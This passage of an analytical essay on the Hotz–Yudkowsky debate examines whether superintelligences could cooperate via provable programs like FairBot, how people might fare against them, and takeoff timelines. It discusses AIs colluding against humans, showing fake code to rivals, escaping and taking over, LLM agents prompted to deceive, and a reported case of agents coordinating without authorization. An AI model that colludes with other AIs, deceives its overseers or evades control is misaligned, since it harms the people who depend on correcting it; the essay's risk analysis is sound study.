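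The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb showed that if the axioms prove □P → P, meaning "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", they also prove P. The condition is hard to meet. For an unsolved problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, the axioms cannot prove that a proof of it would be correct unless they already prove the hypothesis. The FairBots meet the condition because they are programmed to cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation.

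Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The code shows that □B → A and □A → B, since each FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of the joint statement "A and B" has a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
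4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the axioms prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids circular reasoning by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true", and suppose that S has a proof. The axioms are strong enough to check proofs, so they also prove that S has one. P follows from S and the fact that S has a proof, so P has a proof too. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. Therefore, if S has a proof, then P is true. This statement is S, so S now has a proof, and P follows.

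The same reasoning can also lead both programs to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, examined a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It seems friendlier than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Two clever AIs that can read each other's code therefore still need the right rule to cooperate, although superintelligences could presumably work this out as well as Critch and colleagues did.

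### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot can safely defect against an opponent that would cooperate even with DefectBot.

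PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms to check how an opponent treats DefectBot. FairBot, for instance, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that FairBot defects requires the axioms of arithmetic to be consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so PrudentBot adds their consistency as a further axiom for this check.

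With the payoffs above, FairBot and PrudentBot do as follows against each opponent (their own payoff comes first).

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital. It almost never does, but nobody thinks they should return the favour by infecting their friends.

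People dealing with superintelligences might be in much the same position as the virus. If they cannot predict what an AI will do, they cannot make their own choice depend on it, and PrudentBot defects against any opponent whose choice is fixed in advance. AIs that followed PrudentBot's rule could cooperate with one another and still defect against people.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results implied that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet". Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. In the debate, Yudkowsky went further than the paper, which he co-wrote, by relying on superintelligences to solve the problems it left open.

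### Limited time and tangled programs

Hotz accepted that the method worked for modal agents, programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. He did not accept that it would work for programs in general, or for systems that have limited time to decide.

Critch had partly answered the point about limits seven years before the debate. His FairBot looks for a proof of up to k characters that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. He proved that two of these programs still cooperate with each other if k is large enough. The proof they need has to mention k, but its length grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k, and even a billion has only ten digits. As k rises, the proof eventually fits within the limit. The result holds for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other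 will, even if they are not copies or use different programming languages.

A program's limit on proof length can easily be too low. Critch and colleagues pit their benefit-of-the-doubt program against DefectBot. If the program can check only proofs of ten characters or fewer, it fails to prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

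But Hotz had written about a limit on time, which is different from a limit on the length of a proof. A program that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order may take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues replied that the programs can search in any order, and that two programs which tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. A practical program would have to guess well enough to avoid most of the search. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but nobody seems to have built them by 2022, and they listed this as an open problem. They also could not say whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power exists, although Barasz and colleagues had said in 2014 that they could construct one.

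Hotz therefore had a point about practice. A commenter under Mowshowitz's notes asked for a concrete system that had done well in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and another reader linked to these three papers, which are all theoretical. The first commenter recalled that some people had entered programs like FairBot in a 2013 tournament, and that a program that chose at random had won.

Hotz was also right that no method can work out what every possible program will do. But an AI only has to understand its opponent's program, and an opponent that wants cooperation has a reason to make that program easy to understand. FairBot defects against a program too tangled for it to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues suggest that code that is easy to check might come to have an advantage in a population containing programs like FairBot, though they leave open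 when this would happen.

Even short, clear programs can be hard to predict when they meet. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a FairBot with a length limit meets their benefit-of-the-doubt program, though each is only a few lines long. They guess that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent, since an opponent can punish another program for any feature of its code. So a superintelligence choosing a program to submit would have to guess what kinds of programs its rivals were likely to send.

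### Negotiators in place of minds

Hotz's most practical objection was that he would be extremely reluctant to hand over source code in a negotiation. As a hacker, he had good reason to be, since anyone who can read a system's code can look for ways to break into it. He also expected AIs to remain masses of numbers that nobody can interpret, in which case reading the code would tell a rival little.

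People who discussed the debate on LessWrong proposed a way around both problems. Each AI could write a small, simple negotiator program to play the game for it. The negotiators would run inside a closed system that revealed only their decision, so neither AI would have to show the other its own code or its negotiator's. The AIs' inscrutable weights would not matter, because the proofs would be about the negotiators. Companies already do something similar when they act through written bylaws, which outsiders can read even though they cannot read the directors' minds.

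The negotiators also don't need to prove that cooperation is certain. In another of Critch and colleagues' designs, a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent. But each program still has to prove something about the other's probabilities. Such a proof might be possible for a short negotiator, but nobody can produce one for a large neural network.

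Another commenter objected that an AI could cheat by sending an honest negotiator that knew nothing of the AI's real plans, letting it win as many concessions as possible, and then ignoring its promises. The negotiator's decision is binding only if the negotiator controls the resources at stake. If it can promise a truce but the AI that sent it keeps the weapons, the two AIs are still playing the original prisoner's dilemma.

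Superintelligences could cooperate by building a successor together. They would agree on a compromise between their goals, design a new AI to pursue it, check the design, and hand over everything they own. They would probably have to make the handover gradually, so that neither could gain much by stopping halfway. The plan works only if they can solve alignment, which Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do and Hotz suspected nobody could.

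### Formal languages

A negotiator written in a language like Coq or Lean would be easiest to trust. Programmers can write a program in these languages together with a proof that it does what they specified, and the computer checks the proof. Critch and colleagues recommend Coq and a similar system, HOL, for experiments with programs that reason about one another.

Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs would use such languages. Hotz wrote that people seldom use them because finding a working program is harder in them, and that an AI would face the same difficulty because it has nothing to do with human limitations. He added that anyone who writes no bugs at all is working too slowly and will lose to a competitor who tolerates some.

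AI has since become much better at this kind of search, and by 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research mathematics in Lean. This makes it harder to argue that a superintelligence will fail at the search. An AI can try many proofs and use a computer to reject the invalid ones. But a mathematician starts with an exact statement to prove, while someone who wants to verify a negotiator must first define exactly what would count as betrayal, and the proof will be useless if the definition leaves something out.

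Hotz's point about speed may still hold for most software. But an AI could write most of its code quickly, with bugs, and take more care with the few programs that a treaty depended on. Competition would prevent this only if even a short delay were fatal.

### The program that really runs

A proof about a program is worthless if the other side is secretly running a different one. An AI that wants to exploit a rival can show it FairBot's code while running DefectBot. Hotz mentioned the security risk of sharing code, but several viewers thought this kind of deception was the bigger problem.

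Trusted hardware can help AIs check what software the others are running. Some phones contain a chip with a secret key that the rest of the phone cannot read, and the chip can use the key to sign a report of what software the phone is running. Two AIs could exchange reports like this, but they would have to trust whoever made the chips, and one of them might have made its own. People could supply the chips, but AIs that were plotting against people might not trust them.

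One viewer suggested a test that doesn't depend on trusting a manufacturer. Alice sends Carol a program that takes ten seconds on a chip Alice knows well, but at least twenty on the fastest machine that could imitate that chip. The program generates a secret key and uses it to reply. If the reply arrives after about ten and a half seconds, Alice can conclude that the program is running on the real chip with nobody looking inside. The test fails if Carol has secretly built a faster machine than Alice thought possible, or has tampered with the chip.

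These checks can show that a particular computer is running an honest program, but none of them can show that its owner has no other computers. To be sure of a truce, a superintelligence would have to search everywhere a rival might hide a factory or an army, and although it might be good at searching, the rival would be good at hiding them.

### Enforcement and repeated play

People cooperate all the time without reading one another's minds. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes several ways institutions make this possible. Players may meet again, or their disputes may be linked, as in trade negotiations. Somebody outside the game may reward cooperation or be able to enforce the players' promises.

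Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two players face the payoffs above and each stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. A player who always cooperates gets 2 points a round. One who defects gets 3 points immediately and then 1 point in every later round. If *p* is the chance after each round that there will be another, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *p* is at least one half.

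Hotz's argument was about a game played only once, but superintelligences that shared a solar system would presumably deal with one another many times. Even so, a successful surprise attack might leave the victim unable to retaliate, and then the attacker would face no later rounds. Repetition would keep the peace only if each AI could survive an attack and hit back. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would have weapons that allowed this, and a truce could also break down if one AI grew much faster than the others.

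If no AI can be sure of surviving, the AIs need someone to enforce their promises to one another. Superintelligences would have no higher authority to do this unless they created one, such as a successor they might build together. But they would have to trust one another enough to create it before it could protect them.

### Alliances that turn on their members

Agreements are harder to keep with more than two players. Barasz and colleagues mention the problem of three AIs that can read one another's code and must divide a prize, which they all lose if no two of them agree on a split. Suppose the prize is 100 points and two AIs agree to take 50 each. The AI they left out can break this up by offering one of them 60 points and keeping 40 for itself. The AI that now has nothing can then offer the one with 40 an equal split. The bargaining can go on forever, because two of the three AIs would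 always do better under some other split. Reading one another's code does not help, because none of them is hiding anything.

One viewer described how this might look among superintelligences. Ten AIs agree to attack humanity, divide what they take, and never betray one another. Nine of them then decide that the tenth's goals are too different from their own, divide its share, and again promise never to betray one another. Eight of the nine then do the same to the ninth, and so on.

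Yudkowsky could reply that superintelligences would foresee this. When nine AIs attack the tenth, the weakest of the nine knows it is probably next, so it has good reason to insist on an agreement that protects every member. Such an agreement would still need enforcing, and the strongest AIs might not think they need its protection.

According to another viewer's summary, Hotz said that factions of AIs with different goals might join forces, defeat a rival and split its resources. This suggests that he did not expect constant betrayal. His view is more plausible as a claim that alliances among AIs would not last than as a claim that AIs could never form them. But even a temporary alliance could last long enough to defeat humans and kill them.

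### Experiments with language models

For a long time, research on programs that read each other's code was almost all theoretical. Language models can now write these programs, and researchers have begun to observe what they do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether the models could understand such programs. They took 239 human-written programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

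OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was correct on about 88 per cent of the programs when the researchers hid names that might have revealed a strategy, and on about 84 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder for all the models to predict.

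This is some evidence against Hotz's doubt that practical AIs could analyse each other, since the models did fairly well without formal proofs. But the best model was wrong about one program in eight, which is a poor basis for a truce if a single mistake could be fatal. The programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a language model. An AI planning a betrayal would try much harder to disguise it.

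Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese language model, play against each other with different instructions. Some were told to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each copy wrote a program that could read its opponent's code and then play ten rounds of a game. The copies then looked at each other's programs and the results, and rewrote their own programs. They did this ten times per run, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times.

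The two games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for a coin of their own colour but loses two if the opponent takes it. Players can greedily take every coin they reach or cooperate by taking only their own colour.

All three kinds of player generally scored highest against the cooperative players. The deceptive and purely self-interested players exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. Only the deceptive players regularly wrote code to mislead their opponents, and this gave them little advantage.

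The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The models kept studying each other's programs between matches, but the programs mostly reacted to what the opponent had done. The programs cooperated largely because the game was repeated, as people often do, so their cooperation is weak evidence about the one-shot game Hotz had in mind.

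The researchers also used the scores to calculate what would happen in a large population where successful types spread and unsuccessful ones died out. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested players took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperators or deceivers could sustain itself, depending on which players were common at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that they tested only two-player games with perfect transparency, and that the models had probably read about strategies like tit-for-tat in their training data. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which AIs that could see into each other, and learned by trial and error, did not settle on cooperation.

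In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated with each other without authorization. This shows that AIs can work together in ways their makers did not intend, but it is weak evidence that rival superintelligences could cooperate. The agents came from the same company and had similar tasks, so they had little to gain by betraying each other. Two superintelligences with opposed goals would each have a great deal to gain from betrayal and could hide their plans much better.

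## Whether people with weaker AIs could hold their own

Even if superintelligences never formed a lasting alliance, a single one might be able to kill everyone. Hotz answered that he would fight back, with other people and his own AIs. About 26 minutes into the debate, according to Mowshowitz's notes, Yudkowsky compared people to planets. He said some AIs would be moons that help them, but others would be suns, and no number of planets and moons could beat a sun.

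Yudkowsky added that the suns would work together against people, but his comparison works just as well with one sun. It holds only if the strongest AIs are far ahead of the ones on people's side and many weaker minds do not add up to a stronger one. Planets are an odd illustration of the second condition, because mass does add up, and about a thousand Jupiters would weigh as much as the Sun.

Hotz thought that intelligence adds up too. In his post of 16 August, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he put the computing power of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops and that of all machines at 2, a ratio of 80,000 to one (a zettaflop is a thousand billion billion calculations a second). He wasn't sure whether people or machines work together better, and decided to "consider that a wash". Yudkowsky had agreed in the debate that people have more total computing power, but called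 the comparison misleading because people combine their thinking so badly.

Voting shows how much the result can vary. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a crowd can do far better than its members on questions they roughly understand, but worse on questions that mislead most of them. A superintelligence at war with people would presumably try to mislead most of them.

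### Kasparov versus the World

Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about this using a chess game. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, began a game on a Microsoft website against anybody who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose each move by vote. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves to the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

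Voting alone doesn't explain why the crowd played so well, since Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier crowd of internet voters in 1996. The 1999 crowd had a better organizer in Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. She kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with everybody's suggestions and refutations, and players much stronger than her began sending her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

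A computer analysis later proved that the World could still have drawn at that point. It made the losing mistake on move 54. The other three advisers recommended queen moves that would have held the draw, but the crowd followed Krush, who recommended giving up a pawn.

Hotz said that with more practice the World would have won easily. The mistake on move 54 gives him some support, since the right move was available and a better-run team might have chosen it. Later crowds have had mixed results. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of about 70,000 in 29 days (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). The following year, 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen in a game that Michigan Public (2025) described as an intense contest lasting six and a half weeks. Carlsen told Chess.com that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess"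 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

The crowd won none of these games. Its draw with Carlsen is still impressive, because he was the top-ranked player in the world and the crowd presumably had nobody as good. But the games show that total computing power is a poor measure of ability. The World lost to Kasparov even though, by Hotz's measure, it had more than 50,000 times his computing power, a lead not far below the one Hotz says people have over machines.

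Yudkowsky replied that no group of people, however much they practised, could beat Stockfish 15. He is almost certainly right. Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, two years before he beat the World, and chess programs have become much stronger since then. Krush's method let the crowd use the best idea any of its members had, but it couldn't help them answer a move whose purpose none of them understood.

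Chess players start with the same pieces, but in a war with an AI, people would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and land. Even a beginner can beat the chess engine Stockfish if the engine has only a king and a few pawns. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, a superintelligence would have to overcome a large material disadvantage, perhaps by inventing new technology or by persuading people to work for it, which has no equivalent in chess.

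### Companies as superintelligences

Before Hotz compared companies to intelligent machines, Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had described corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a mind that thinks faster than people, a mind that thinks better, and a group of minds that is far more capable together. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says companies are closest to the third kind, but notes that Bostrom reserved the term "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

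How much a group gains depends on whether its members can divide up the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky largely wrote, gives the example of aircraft design, where Boeing's engineers can work on different parts and together design a far better airliner than any of them could alone. Go does not divide like this. The article suggests that if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have chosen its best player but would probably not have played much better than that person. A company also cannot think faster by hiring more people.

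Arbital's article says corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. The draw with Carlsen suggests this is a little too pessimistic about groups. War also involves a lot of work that is easy to divide, such as making weapons and breaking codes. People would have an advantage in that work if the AI were a single mind, but it could run many copies of itself, which might cooperate much better than employees do.

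A LessWrong reader who commented on AISafety.info's article saw no reason why human-level minds, organized cleverly enough, could not emulate a greater one. This is true in principle, since a huge staff of clerks with pencils could play chess exactly as well as Stockfish by carrying out all its calculations. But Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, so the clerks could not finish a game within their lifetimes.

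Hotz also pointed out that GPT-4 was a collection of smaller "experts". Yudkowsky agreed, but did not expect this to remain true of the most capable systems. The example is weak evidence for what crowds of people can do, because engineers train the parts of a network together. The parts also pass thousands of numbers to one another directly, while people have to put their thoughts into words.

Even if companies count as superintelligences, it doesn't follow that superintelligences are safe. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by Robert Miles, points out that some people who accept the comparison conclude that companies are a serious threat and need much tighter control. Companies are also made up of people, which is a safeguard an AI would lack. As Arbital's article puts it, even a tobacco company's staff might balk at being turned into paperclips.

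### Teams of people and AIs

Hotz said that a person with a computer is already far more capable than a person without one. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all the ability still lay in the person. Later studies of people working with AI support Hotz's comparison, but they provide little support for the idea that people with weaker AIs could hold their own against a stronger one.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that updates itself as new studies appear, combines 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. People with AI did better by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

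In 171 comparisons, the researchers also tested the AI alone. In these, the teams did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An earlier version of the review, published in 2024 and covering mostly older kinds of AI, found a loss of 0.23. The results vary greatly from study to study, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, the person alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

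*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that people can worsen a good AI's results by rejecting its correct advice or interfering with work it already does better. They can also trust it when it is wrong. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 review found that teams typically beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Teams gained when they were creating content and lost when they were making decisions. In a 2021 experiment on three difficult tasks, people did not raise performance above the AI's own, even in situations that were new to the AI.

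None of these experiments put a team of people and AIs against a more capable AI. They mostly measured performance on set tasks, and a war would give people more time to learn how to use their AIs. But the results suggest that once AIs are better than people at planning a defence, adding people to the team may not improve the defence. Whether people could hold their own would then depend on how capable their AIs were compared with the attacker, and on whether those AIs were really on their side.

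### The order of attack

Hotz expected an AI to take Jupiter's atoms before going after people, since nobody is defending Jupiter. Yudkowsky thought it would kill humans first, because they could build rival superintelligences.

An AI could prevent people from building rival AIs without killing anyone. One viewer recalled Yudkowsky saying that the first superintelligence would obviously take away people's ability to make AI chips. In a separate exchange on Twitter, Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, told Yudkowsky that stopping people from building AIs seemed much easier than exterminating them. He said that he might kill an ant in his house but wouldn't waste time on all the ants outside. David Xu replied that if the difference in power is large enough, the easiest way to stop an opponent is to destroy it. Either could be right, depending on whether killing everyone would be harder than guarding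 them forever.

Yudkowsky's reason for an AI to attack people early is strongest for the first superintelligence, which has no rivals yet. In the crowded future that Hotz expected, killing people would not remove the rivals that already existed. But that future also weakens Hotz's argument about Jupiter. If many AIs are competing for matter and energy, some will go after Jupiter too, and it will no longer be undefended. The AIs would also start out on Earth, where the power stations and factories are, and might fight over those first.

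An AI with no interest in people's atoms could still kill people by accident. Some viewers argued that it would start on Earth because plants and animals are a convenient source of material, and because machines that feed on them could multiply quickly. One suggested that an AI planning to take Earth apart later might first cool it with a sunshade in space, which would kill people long before the AI needed their atoms.

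Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, complained that the two men spent a lot of time discussing the strategies of superhuman agents, although both agreed that people cannot predict those strategies. This is a fair criticism of both claims about who would be attacked first. Someone who plays Stockfish can be confident of losing even if they cannot predict its opening move. Similarly, Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would win is easier to defend than his claim about how it would begin.

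If the AIs went to the other planets first, they could still come back. Hotz told Patel that this would be a problem for future generations, which might reassure someone who cares only about people alive today, if the delay is long enough. A delay could also give people time to solve alignment, but Hotz suspected that alignment has no solution. People would also be unlikely to catch up in strength, because machines multiply about ten times as fast as people do, according to the figures in Hotz's post.

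When Patel asked near the end why any of this would save people, the discussion turned to whether superintelligences might keep humans around because they liked them, or leave them alone as humans have left some of nature alone. But humans have also driven many species extinct without wanting to, usually by taking their habitat.

### Playing AIs off against one another

If superintelligences cannot make reliable agreements, people might survive by setting them against each other. Small countries have sometimes done this with larger ones by offering their support to whichever side gave them better terms.

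People could bargain in this way only if their support could change the outcome. Suppose two AIs at war have strengths of 10 and 9, and people have a strength of 2. Whichever AI the people join will win, so both have a reason to make them a good offer. If the AIs have strengths of 1,000 and 900, people cannot change the result, so neither AI needs them. People's strength has to be greater than the gap between the rivals, so they would be safest among AIs that were closely matched. Even then, the winner would have no use for its human allies after the war.

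People would also have to judge which AI was stronger and which was telling the truth. A LessWrong commenter thought the smarter AIs were much more likely to play people off against their enemies than people were to do this to the AIs. For instance, an AI could tell one government that a rival's AI was about to attack, and let that government fight on its behalf. Another viewer paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that people could no more take part in deals between superintelligences than ants could read a human contract.

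D'Angelo suggested that laws might protect people if their own cleverness could not. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, but they do not usually conspire against the public. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everybody else. D'Angelo replied that they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that many wouldn't, but said that building an AI with that attitude is the alignment problem. The example supports Hotz's position only if some of the AIs care about people or depend on them, as lawyers do.

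### Hunting an escaped AI

People could use weaker AIs to hunt hostile AIs instead of bargaining with them. One viewer pointed out that the developers of an escaped superintelligence would still have earlier models, the chips that ran them, and saved copies of the superintelligence itself. He compared the escaped AI to Batman, whose car is far better than anything the police or the military have. In a realistic world, he argued, the military would build similar vehicles with the same technology and hunt him down.

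Unlike the military's vehicles, the weaker AIs might not be loyal. An earlier copy of the escaped AI might want the same things and help it instead of hunting it. The viewer suggested preventing this with AIs that keep no memory between tasks and cannot communicate with the outside. But an AI can do harm through its work alone, as in the earlier example of the chip with a hidden radio receiver. If people put such chips in the drones they sent after the escaped AI, the AI could take control of them.

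People could ask a different developer's AI to check every design for hidden flaws. This would work best if Hotz was right that AIs cannot cooperate, since the second AI would have no reason to hide the first one's flaws. But the second AI would also have to be good enough to find them, and a subtle flaw in a much more capable AI's design might get past every checker people had.

Software might be easier to secure than chips. One proposal was for AIs to rewrite important programs piece by piece in formal languages, with proofs that certain kinds of attack could not succeed. People would review the specifications, and a captive copy of the escaped AI would try to break in with full access to the code. Other viewers objected that real chips do not behave exactly as the proofs assume, and that it is extremely hard to specify everything a large program should do. Existing software has so many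 flaws that an AI could take over most valuable targets unless people finished the rewriting before it escaped. An AI that couldn't get in through the software could still attack physically.

The hunters' chances depend mostly on how much weaker they are than the escaped AI. If it is only slightly better than the previous model, thousands of copies of that model, with most of the world's chips and weapons, might well defeat it. If it is as far ahead of them as Stockfish is of a crowd of chess players, extra copies may not help at all. People would have hunters of nearly equal ability only if each generation of AI was a small improvement on the last, or if the escaped AI could not improve itself much before they found it.

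## How fast superintelligence could arrive and take over

An escaped AI's lead would depend largely on how fast AI was improving when it escaped. Hotz repeatedly brought up speed in the debate, but he was not always asking about the same thing. The table sorts the main exchanges by whether they concerned arrival, takeoff or takeover, with times from Mowshowitz's notes.

| From | What Hotz said | Period |
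|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | An AI could not run away inside a server farm and kill everyone. | Takeoff and takeover |
| 0:11 | People need a date so that they know when to shut AI down. | Arrival |
| 0:14 | The question is how short a doubling time is too short. | Takeoff |
| 0:43 | There will be time to solve alignment, and politicians will ask whether superintelligence is 1, 10 or 1,000 years away. | Takeoff, then arrival |
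| 0:44 | There will be no superintelligence within ten years. | Arrival |
| 0:46 | AIs will take the other planets before they come for people. | Takeover |
| 1:29 | He had come to argue against a foom of under ten years. | Takeoff |

Three minutes after asking for a date, Hotz was talking about growth rates. A doubling time gives a date only if you know how many doublings are left, and he didn't offer a number until his blog post the next day. At 0:44 he claimed that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years, but by 1:29 he was presenting that claim as a denial of foom, a very fast takeoff. Superintelligence arriving in 2040 after a two-week takeoff would fit the first claim but contradict the second.

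Yudkowsky wasn't entirely consistent either. He said that timing is very hard to predict, but when Hotz hoped there would be enough time to solve alignment, Yudkowsky answered that progress would not be that slow. Someone can rule out very slow progress without naming a date, but that requires a separate argument, and Mowshowitz records none beyond Yudkowsky's low opinion of the people working on the problem.

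### Predicting the date

Viewers reported Hotz's forecasts differently. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but that AIs might surpass people at all tasks in that time, or might take fifty years. According to another viewer's summary on LessWrong, he expected such AIs in 15 to 50 years, and his ten-year claim was that a superintelligence could not both exist and gain the power to kill humanity by then.

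On Mowshowitz's account, an AI better than people at everything, including designing AIs, could exist by 2033 without having become a superintelligence, if it appeared late in the decade or improved slowly. On the other account, no such AI exists before 2038. By late November 2026, about a third of Hotz's ten years had passed without a superintelligence, so his forecast had not yet been proved wrong.

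Yudkowsky asked Hotz how he knew. Hotz agreed that prediction is hard, but said that in 2015 he had predicted there would be no self-driving cars within ten years. Mowshowitz thought this prediction had already failed, at least technically. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in American cities by then.

Yudkowsky would say only that he expected AGI within our lifetime. He thought the end point was much easier to predict than the date. Someone who leaves a cup of coffee on a table can be sure that it will cool to room temperature without knowing when. The comparison helps only if the end point is that clear, and Hotz did not agree that it was. But *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* fairly criticizes Hotz's response. It agrees with him that dates matter, but argues that he never answered the point about prediction and instead treated not knowing the date as a reason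 to think it was decades off.

Yudkowsky was still making a similar point in late 2026. OpenAI had published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and proposed it as a shared measure for rival laboratories. Yudkowsky replied that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity. OpenAI had made most of its progress in between by training models further after they had learned to predict text. A forecaster who predicted the perplexity curve exactly in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress, unless, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

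### Sixteen doublings

Hotz's post gives a figure missing from the debate, the number of doublings machines would need to match the total computing power of human brains. He estimated that human brains had 80,000 times the computing power of the world's machines, a gap of about 16 doublings (2^16 = 65,536). The machines had 2 zettaflops in total and manufacturers were adding about half a zettaflop a year, so Hotz assumed that the total would double every four years. At that rate, machines would catch up after about 65 years, in 2088.

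Even Hotz's own inputs suggest a somewhat earlier date. Adding half a zettaflop a year to a stock of 2 zettaflops is 25 per cent annual growth. If production keeps growing in proportion to the stock, as he assumed, the stock doubles every 3.1 years. His rate also covers every computer in the world, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and the stock of specialized AI chips has grown much faster. If those chips come to make up most of the total, the date depends heavily on how fast their stock grows.

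| Doubling time | Years to catch up | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 65 | 2088 |
| 3.1 years | 51 | 2074 |
| 1 year | 16 | 2039 |
| 6 months | 8 | 2031 |

None of these is a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Hotz was comparing the computing power of all machines with that of all people, but the first superintelligence doesn't have to match all of humanity. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, which Yudkowsky disputed, the machines of 2023 already equalled about 100,000 people. That might be plenty for one very capable mind if somebody knew how to write the software. Hotz can't have meant 2088 as the arrival date himself, since he had said the day before that AIs might surpass people at everything within ten or fifty years.

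### The tasks AI could finish by late 2026

Researchers now have a more direct way to track progress than counting chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people need for each. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour, its 50 per cent time horizon is an hour. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months.

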